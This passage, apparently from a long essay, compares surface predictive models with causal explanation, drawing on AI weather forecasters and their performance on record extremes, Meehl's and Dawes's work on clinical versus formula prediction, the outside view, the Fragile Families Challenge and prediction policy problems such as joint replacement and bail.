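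The backward result should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing wipe out differences in the air, as stirring does with milk in coffee. Running the equations in reverse means recreating those differences from almost nothing, so tiny errors grow rapidly and a physics-based model soon breaks down. A surface model doesn't face this problem in the same way, because it can use a correlation between today's weather and tomorrow's to predict either from the other.

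The networks also lacked the butterfly effect. The phrase usually means that a small disturbance can eventually change the weather, but meteorologists also use it to mean that smaller errors grow faster. The tiniest errors affect the smallest and quickest motions, where they multiply within hours and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the error in the starting state therefore adds less forecasting time than the last, and even near-perfect observations would not allow forecasts beyond a certain limit. Physics-based models behave this way, but in the learned models small errors grew exponentially at the same moderate rate whatever their size.

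To test whether coarse data were responsible, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a system they could record in full, a version of Lorenz 96. This set of equations serves as a toy atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and the same measure of error, some on the slow variables alone and others on both kinds. Successive examples were one, five or ten steps apart in the program that solved the equations.

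Like the real weather models, the networks given the coarsest data (only the slow variables, at every tenth step) forecast well, could also predict backwards in time, and had no butterfly effect. The networks given complete data behaved more like the equations, in that small errors grew explosively and backward predictions blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

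The slow variables depend on the fast ones mostly through their combined effect, and a network can learn the average of that effect without following each fast variable. A network that does follow them has to forecast them too, and its errors in the fast variables soon spoil its forecast of the slow ones. In the true system, small errors in the slow variables grew about eight times faster than in the network trained on the coarsest data. Leaving out the fast variables is like dropping a weak cause from a regression.

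The researchers then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023. It has four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, all trained on ERA5. Between the 24-hour and 1-hour versions, the length of a skilful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and small errors began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect.

Accumulated error could also explain the Pangu-Weather result, because every step adds some error and a two-day forecast takes the 1-hour version 48 steps but the 24-hour version only two. The 1-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than is physically plausible. The toy system gives clearer evidence about the butterfly effect, because networks that took the shortest steps but had only the slow variables still mostly lacked the effect.

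Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain why learned forecasts work far better than the old estimates allowed. They say that anyone comparing learned models with physics-based ones would also have to consider how good the physics-based models' parameterisations are. At least two other factors contribute to the learned models' lead.

Part of the learned models' advantage comes from simple statistical correction. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the physics-based ensemble on a measure that combines accuracy and stated uncertainty, and an operational version of GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, scored 17% better. Adjusting the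 physics-based ensemble with a short formula for each location, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved its score by 14% and closed more than half of the gap to WeatherNext 2. Much of the physics-based model's disadvantage in local temperature is therefore a regular error that anyone with its past forecasts can remove.

The other is how people score the forecasts. Developers trained the earlier networks to minimise average error, so their forecasts lie near the middle of the possible futures, while HRES follows just one of them. Squared error therefore penalises HRES in the same way as a single run of a chaotic population model. Comparing ensembles with ensembles removes this advantage, and the learned models still perform better. But the difference between an average and a single run matters a great deal for rare events.

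### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model fitted to past weather might fail when the weather is unlike anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, a period that covered most of the learned models' training data. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave could produce many of these records, because neighbouring cells and successive times count separately.

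They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, along with operational versions of the first two, against the physics-based model HRES. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models generally had smaller errors, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, with the largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

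The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, as if loosely capped near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES was much less affected. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected that newer models trained on the same history would probably share it. "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang said in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

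All the learned models in that study were deterministic, meaning that they gave one forecast instead of a range. Such a forecast will look bad on record-breaking days even if it is the best possible average. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. The temperature will beat the record on about 16% of such days. It averages about 41°C on those days, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. On the rarer days that beat the record by more than 2 degrees, the temperature averages 42.7°C and the forecast is 4.7 degrees too low on average. The error therefore grows with the margin over the record, even though 38°C is the best single forecast.

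If an evaluator checks forecasts only on days when something extreme happened, a forecaster does better by always predicting extremes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and added other tests. HRES still beat GraphCast when they used only cases where both models had predicted a record. HRES was also ahead when they counted hits and false alarms at different warning thresholds.

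Zhang later joined a team that investigated the dispute. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three deterministic learned models on the records of 2022, scoring all four against the same data. The table gives their results for heat, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one that occurred |
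|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly predicted more of the records partly because it predicted so many. It did best when the researchers scored only the records that occurred, but lost badly at longer ranges on a score that also counted false alarms. That second score is also biased, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When the researchers recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them, no model did best consistently, and all four seemed to contain roughly the same information about extremes. Someone who must never miss a heatwave might still reasonably choose HRES, but its lead on records is weak evidence that only physics-based models can extrapolate.

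### Newer models on the same kind of test

In October 2026, two teams published tests of learned ensembles, which forecast a range of outcomes and so can assign a probability to a record. Wessel and colleagues again used the maximum for 1979 to 2017 as the record and looked at heat over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken, and the operational GenCast was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with between 9% and 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability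 to values near it.

The size of this lead depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analyses from which HRES forecasts start, and the developers of both learned models had fine-tuned them on such data. Those analyses contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes did better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles did better again, but by a smaller margin. Half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with about 62% for the physics-based ensemble.

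Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, studied how well models forecast records broken by increasingly large margins. They compared four learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in 2022, using ERA5 as the main reference and measuring each margin against the normal variation at that place. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range and margin. For heat, their advantage increased with the margin, whereas the April study had found the opposite for deterministic models. For wind, one learned ensemble did better throughout, two lost their advantage for large margins at longer ranges, and the smallest did worse than the physics-based ensemble at every range.

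Much of the learned ensembles' gain on heat records came from days when no record was set. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat records of the largest margin, two standard deviations, about eight times as often as they happened, and the learned ensembles scored better by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases when such a record occurred, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. On the 203 most extreme cold cases, however, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

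The same researchers repeated the test of deterministic models for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature, the learned models had smaller errors when scored against ERA5, but HRES did when scored against its own analyses. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. Learned models also underestimated peak winds in cyclones, so the evidence that they underestimate extremes is strongest for wind.

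These tests don't fully settle whether the networks can extrapolate. Heat that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data can use patterns learned from Madrid to forecast London. WeatherNext 2's training data also ran to 2021, so it included some of the values that count as records relative to 1979 to 2017. Still, the newer results show that learned models can forecast local records well, at least for temperature.

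### The debt to physics

Learned weather models depend on physics-based ones at several stages, so perhaps their success shows only that physics works. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence. The training data come from reanalysis, which requires a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. The starting state for each forecast usually comes from data assimilation, which also requires a physics-based model. For forecasts several weeks ahead, learned models often take physics-based forecasts as inputs. If physics-based modelling declined, the learned models' data, starting states and benchmarks would get worse too.

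Some systems, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, forecast directly from observations, without a physics-based starting state. But Beucler and colleagues point out that even these rely on observational products with physical modelling built into them. For example, a satellite measures radiation, and converting that into a temperature requires physics. Nobody can observe the whole atmosphere by eye, the way Babylonian astronomers observed eclipses.

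This is a good objection to the claim that nobody needs explanation at all, but a weaker one to the claim about prediction. In the comparison of heat forecasts by Wessel and colleagues, the learned and physics-based ensembles both started from the European Centre's analyses, which physics had helped produce. From there, the learned ensembles used fitted associations instead of the physical equations, and they did better.

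A network can beat the kind of physics-based model that helped to produce its training data because that data, a reanalysis, is also repeatedly corrected using observations. The network learns from these corrected states. A physics-based forecast gets no such corrections once it has started, so the errors from its own faults build up.

Learned models also inherit errors from their training data. Wessel and colleagues found that each learned model did better when evaluated against the dataset it was trained on than against the other. Cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5, for example, and extra training on the same data would not correct that error.

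### Good forecasts with the wrong physics

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether learned forecasts reproduce physical relationships that nobody built into them, in this case how the wind's energy moves between scales. In the atmosphere's large-scale flow, energy moves, on net, from smaller motions to larger ones. Three purely learned ensembles had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for the rest, did reproduce it, although it had too little energy at intermediate scales. All four reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. The study used a single starting date, in June 2021, so the details could differ in other weather.

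Ordinary accuracy scores don't always reveal such faults. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 820 episodes of extreme heat, cold, rain and tropical cyclones, and calculates 25 physical quantities for them, such as the rate at which winds bring moisture into a region. For the tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 of the usual variables, yet their scores for physical structure differed by 9.5 points out of 100. The best model also varied with the process. In heavy rain, GraphCast was the most accurate on the amount of water vapour in the air, while FengWu, another learned model, was the most accurate on how the vapour moved and gathered. These scores measure agreement with ERA5, so they can't reveal a fault that a model shares with it.

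Learned weather models can pick up some physical structure from fitting data. In tropical cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. The weather model FGN was trained with a separate score for each variable, so its training never rewarded matching wind to pressure correctly. Chalumeau and colleagues nevertheless found that its storms reproduced this relationship, after accounting for overall biases in its winds and pressures.

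A forecaster predicting next week's weather may not care whether a model moves energy between scales correctly, as long as the storm arrives where the model put it. Getting such processes right matters more in climate science, where people want to know what would happen if they changed something, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Beucler and colleagues judge that learning such responses from observations alone isn't feasible, because many of the relevant conditions have never occurred. They want greenhouse gases and other outside influences to be separate inputs to a learned climate model, so that a user can change one and hold the others fixed. They also want models tested on conditions far from the training data.

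## Do simple formulas predict people better than experts who reason about causes?

Psychologists, doctors and admissions officers often forecast what someone will do by working out what drives them. A therapist who notices that a patient drinks after family quarrels may expect a relapse at Christmas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether forecasts should rest on this kind of causal reasoning or on a formula that combines a few scores. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with putting the question at the centre of applied psychology.

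In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining information about a person. With the clinical method, someone thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues. The mechanical method is a fixed procedure, such as an equation, that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

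Meehl had only about 20 comparisons in 1954. By 2000 there were 136, on subjects across health and behaviour, which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Most of the rest were close to ties. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies, all on mental health practitioners, found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most stringent sample.

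Formulas predict only modestly better than experts, but even when the two do equally well, the formula is preferable because it takes almost no time or money to use. It is harder to say why experts do worse. They may have the wrong theory of the person, or they may apply a good theory badly.

### Choosing the signs and adding up

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked how good a formula has to be to beat an expert. One of his datasets covered 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois, with ten measures for each, including test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. Another 80 graduate students used these measures to predict the first-year grades. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. A regression fitted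 to one part of the data and tested on another reached 0.57.

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, then tried formulas that nobody had fitted to the grades. They put the ten measures on a common scale, decided in advance whether each should count for or against a student, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. These formulas averaged 0.51. Weighting all the measures equally gave 0.60, and no judge did better than that.

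| What the forecast was about | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychiatric patients: neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

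The Oregon judges' score is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students. Among these groups, fitted weights clearly won only for the psychiatric patients. That group was also by far the largest, with 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per score. Illinois had nine students per measure. According to Dawes, fitted weights start to do better than equal weights at 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Below that, the variance in the estimated weights adds more error than the bias from making them all equal.

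Some arithmetic shows why the weights matter so little. Take two predictors on a common scale, x₁ and x₂, which correlate at r. One analyst counts the second twice as heavily as the first, and another does the opposite:

A = x₁ + 2x₂

B = 2x₁ + x₂

The correlation between the two formulas is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). It is 0.80 if the predictors are unrelated, 0.93 when r is 0.5, and 0.98 when r is 0.8. Suppose A has the best possible weights and correlates with the outcome at 0.60. A's errors are then uncorrelated with both predictors, so when r is 0.5, B correlates with the outcome at 0.60 × 0.93, or 0.56, even though it gets the relative importance of the two predictors exactly backwards.

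This stops working if the predictors are negatively correlated. At r = −0.5, the two formulas correlate at only 0.50. Test scores and grades can be negatively correlated among students a university has already admitted, because those with poor scores usually needed good grades to get in.

Giving a variable's weight the wrong sign also does much more damage than giving it the wrong size, and people chose both the signs and the variables. Dawes thinks that expertise lies in these choices, and cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

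The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from such results that experts should sometimes replace their own judgment with a formula that a bright eight-year-old could calculate. They add that finding the formula takes some expertise.

The column for imitated judges helps to separate flaws in the judges' theories from flaws in how they applied them. To build these formulas, researchers fitted a regression to a judge's predictions, ignoring the real outcomes, and then used the regression in place of the judge. Each of the Illinois judges did worse than the formula that imitated them. The formula used the judge's own views about what mattered, without the moods and distractions, so inconsistency must account for part of the experts' failure. But random weights did about as well as the imitations, or better, so the judges' opinions about how much each measure mattered added nothing useful beyond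 knowing which way it pointed.

These studies compared formulas with people, who may have been reasoning about causes or following a hunch. None compared a surface model with a formal causal model. The results are strong evidence against trusting unaided judgement to combine scores, but weaker evidence against the value of causal knowledge, some of which people probably used to choose the scores.

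### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for the expert. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have estimated a weight, but a person who knows what a trip to the cinema involves can see at once that the professor won't go.

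The argument is sound, and causal knowledge does have a real advantage because it applies to cases that the records don't contain. But most of the evidence suggests that experts don't use this advantage well. If clinicians were good at spotting decisive exceptions, they should gain most from talking to the patient. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview.

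More direct tests examine decisions in which people can overrule a formula. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had started testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on bail. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their exceptions no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people can evidently recognize when to make an exception.

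Exceptions also have a downside that is easy to miss. Dawes points out that when a university with a fixed number of places admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent, it must reject a higher-scoring one, who might have turned out to be just as talented if anyone had looked. He also recalls a veterans' hospital that gave up a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious mistakes, and went back to relying on clinicians. Judging by the earlier studies, the clinicians made more mistakes than the formula, but less obvious ones.

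A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula that predicts whether someone will go out, because anyone can verify the injury and its effect is large and familiar. An interviewer's sense that a candidate "has something" lacks both of these advantages.

### The outside view

The crudest formula ignores the details of a case and predicts what usually happened in similar ones. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view in 1993. The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the plan, such as its steps, the people involved and the likely obstacles.

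Kahneman had learned the difference as a member of a team writing a school course on decision-making in Israel. Everyone on the team estimated that the work would take another 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After hearing the estimates, Kahneman asked the team's expert on curricula how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's.

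Large construction projects show the same pattern. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded forecasts by 28% on average, with overruns of about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine projects in ten, and their forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

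Planners can correct for cost overruns without knowing what causes them. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's transport department in 2004, railway planners were to add 40% to their cost estimate if they could accept a 50% chance of going over budget, and 57% if they could accept only a 20% chance. The correction is the same whether the overruns come from wishful thinking or from deliberate lowballing to get a project approved.

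Thinking harder about what could go wrong doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. In an experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. An inside view covers only the obstacles the planner can think of, and plans also fail because of ones the planner didn't foresee.

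The outside view, however, requires someone to choose a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, pressed this point in a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. Yudkowsky accepted that the method can predict how long a thesis will take, because similar things delay most theses. But two processes can look alike and have different causes, and then the record of one doesn't help predict the other. Each side in an argument can also pick the class that supports its view, and the method has no rule for deciding which class to use.

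The dispute was about how fast the world would change once machines could do what human minds do. Hanson took an outside view, arguing that economic growth had sped up enormously twice, with farming and with industry, and that a third jump of similar size would leave the world economy doubling in a week to a month instead of 15 years. Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to redesign its own intelligence would be a new kind of cause, so earlier jumps in growth were weak evidence about its effects.

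Hanson answered that theories about deep causes are too easy to invent, so a theory should succeed on nearby cases, where people can check it, before anyone relies on it for a distant one. That is a fair demand, and it explains why the broken leg example persuades everybody, since the claim that a fracture keeps people at home has a long record. Yudkowsky's claim about self-improving machines had no record when he made it. But Hanson's reference class contained only two transitions, which is very few for fitting a formula. With so little data, the choice between the two views depends mostly on how much one trusts the causal argument itself, and the outside view's successes with railways and theses don't settle that.

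### The Fragile Families Challenge

Experts and formulas can also both predict badly. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, using repeated interviews, tests and home visits. Social scientists designed it to learn what shapes children's lives, and published more than 750 papers from it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised in 2017 to find out how well anyone could predict those lives from the study's data.

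The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also gave entrants six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked them to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers scored the forecasts by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

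The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had lost a job. An ordinary regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the entrants. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Changing the method made little difference, much as Dawes had found when he changed the weights.

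In case the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, a regression on the single most closely related variable came within 0.01 of this complex procedure. The procedure initially did much better for height at 15, with an R² of 0.62 against 0.33 for a regression on the child's sex alone. The gap closed when the researchers added one more variable by hand, the child's height relative to other children at age nine, so most of the accuracy again came from knowing which variables to use.

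More data may not help much either. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people to train on, and others used government registers covering about four million people. The models were scored on F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and wrongly flags few others. F1 reached 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people. A language model and another large neural network, both using the registers, scored 0.57, slightly below a more conventional method.

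The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A formula using only that answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey models failed to beat it. People know things about their plans that aren't in four million official records, and a formula can use that knowledge once researchers ask for it.

Chance also limits how well people can be predicted. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that even someone who knew every relevant fact about the survey's members would score only about 0.86 to 0.94. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* draws on interviews with 40 of the Fragile Families households and similarly concludes that we should expect poor predictions.

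Salganik and colleagues call the contrast between hundreds of papers and such weak forecasts a paradox. Social scientists may understand much less than they think, or they may understand averages while knowing little about any one child. Suppose that tutoring raises grades by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that half of all children get it. Knowing who got it would account for 0.2² × 0.25, or 1%, of the variation in grades. A randomised trial with 5,000 children would easily detect the effect, and it would matter to a school deciding whether to pay for tutoring, even though nobody could use it to predict which children will do well.

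## When is a forecast enough to choose an action?

A forecast can be enough to choose an action even if nobody can change the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, whereas someone considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

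### Umbrellas and rain dances

Both decisions fit one formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small increase in the action changes the payoff at the rate

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the payoff if the outcome stays the same. It usually depends on the outcome, so working it out takes a forecast. For example, an umbrella is worth a lot in heavy rain and nothing in sunshine. The rest of the formula covers what the action achieves by changing the outcome. There, ∂π/∂Y is how much the payoff depends on the outcome, and ∂Y/∂X₀ is the causal effect of the action on the outcome.

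Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain (∂Y/∂X₀ = 0), so the decision to carry one depends only on the forecast. A rain dance with no other benefits or drawbacks (∂π/∂X₀ = 0) is worth doing only if it causes rain, so that decision requires an estimate of the causal effect. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like the umbrella prediction policy problems. A policymaker facing one can use whichever model forecasts best, even if its coefficients are useless as estimates of causal effects.

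The barometer from the earlier example is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. Taking the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of a storm is above one in five. If storms follow 50% of low readings and 7% of the others, the owner should take it after a low reading and leave it at home otherwise, and doesn't need to know anything about air pressure to do so.

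The owner still needs to know that umbrellas keep people dry. This causal knowledge is easy to miss because the formula treats the payoff function as known. The forecast is enough only because someone has already learned what the action does. Nobody has to understand why it works, such as why the fabric repels water.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from finance. A small investor's trades barely affect prices, so the investor can use past prices to work out what a different choice would have earned. A very large fund can't, because its own trades change the prices it is trying to forecast.

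### Operations that come too late to help

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation relieves pain, but recovery takes months, so it does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Surgeons already know roughly what the operation does for patients who survive, but they lack a forecast of who will live long enough to benefit.

The researchers took the records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, who had a joint replaced in 2010. They fitted a regression with 3,305 variables to two-thirds of these patients, with a penalty on large coefficients to limit the variance. They used it to predict which of the other patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused some of them, and including them would have reintroduced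 the causal term.

Overall, about 4% of patients died in that period. Among the 10% with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. Among the top 1%, the rate was 44% according to the paper's table. (Its text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits better with its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.)

In a simulation, the researchers reassigned operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients with an average risk of dying. Across Medicare, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and freed $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Deciding whether that is fair takes more than a better forecast of death.

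The simulation also assumes that the riskiest patients would not have benefited unusually much from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. But these visits measure how much trouble the joint was causing, not how much the operation would have helped.

Bail is another decision that depends heavily on a forecast. Jailing a defendant before trial removes almost all of that person's opportunity to commit crimes outside, so the expected reduction in crime is nearly equal to the crime the defendant would be expected to commit if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that using an algorithm's forecasts could reduce every category of crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people. They add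 that such gains depend on working out what would have happened under different decisions, which is hard because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The savings from better forecasts can be large. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the return on public spending on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each would produce benefits at no net cost to the government. They recommend more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate adoption everywhere.

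An accurate forecast is a poor guide to action if it predicts the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that organisations often forecast an outcome they have recorded, such as hospital readmission, as a stand-in for something they can't measure, such as quality of care.

### Choosing whom to treat

Many decisions differ from the decision to carry an umbrella, because the action is supposed to change the outcome. Hospitals, charities and companies often have too few treatments for everyone and give them to the people at highest risk. This can waste most of the treatments, although it seems humane and requires only a forecast.

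Suppose a hospital has enough of a treatment for 100 people and two groups of 100 patients. Without treatment, 80% of group A and 40% of group B will die. Who should get the treatment depends on how it would change each group's risk of death.

| What the treatment does | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Lives saved by treating A | Lives saved by treating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps B much more than A | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 2 | 20 |
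| Cuts every risk by a quarter | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 20 | 10 |

In the top row, choosing the riskiest patients saves 2 people, and choosing those the treatment helps most saves 20. In the bottom row, the riskiest patients are the right choice. If a treatment removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk, its effect is k times the risk, so ranking people by risk also ranks them by effect. Jail is close to k = 1, where all of the risk is removed.

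Records of untreated patients can't distinguish the two rows, because the untreated risks are the same in both. A hospital could have a perfect forecast of who will die and still not know whom to treat. It needs a trial, or some reason to believe that the treatment's effect rises with the risk.

### When a biased forecast beats a noisy estimate

If the hospital knew the true effects, it should always choose by effect. In practice, it has to estimate them. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues that a model can be bad at estimating effects and still be good at choosing whom to treat. For example, a company might send an offer to anyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. If the true rise is 5 points and the model estimates 9, the company sends the offer either way. An error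 matters only if it puts someone on the wrong side of the threshold or, when the budget is limited, ranks people in the wrong order.

Effects are also harder to estimate than outcomes. An effect is the difference between two rates, so its estimate includes the sampling error of both, and the effect is often much smaller than either rate.

In an invented trial of an advert, 5% of enthusiasts for the product buy it without seeing the advert and 5.5% buy it after seeing it. Among other customers, 1% buy it without seeing the advert and 1.1% buy it after seeing it. The advert's effect is therefore five times as large on enthusiasts, at 0.5 percentage points compared with 0.1. If 2,000 people from each group see the advert and 2,000 don't, the estimated gap between the two effects will have a standard error of about 0.8 points, twice the true gap of 0.4. About 30% of such trials would wrongly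 show a larger effect on the other customers.

Suppose that an analyst looks only at how often people buy without the advert. The gap between the groups is 4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the analyst will almost always rank the groups correctly by the advert's effect, even though the purchase rate is a terrible estimate of the size of that effect.

Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, work out when this happens in a simple model. An analyst can rank people by an estimated effect or by a score, such as the predicted chance of buying. Both contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 1/λ, and the quantity behind the score varies with a standard deviation of λ, so a large λ means that effects are faint and scores are clear. Let ρ be the correlation between the quantity behind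 the score and the true effect. Then

correlation of the estimated effect with the true effect = 1 / √(1 + λ²)

correlation of the score with the true effect = λρ / √(1 + λ²)

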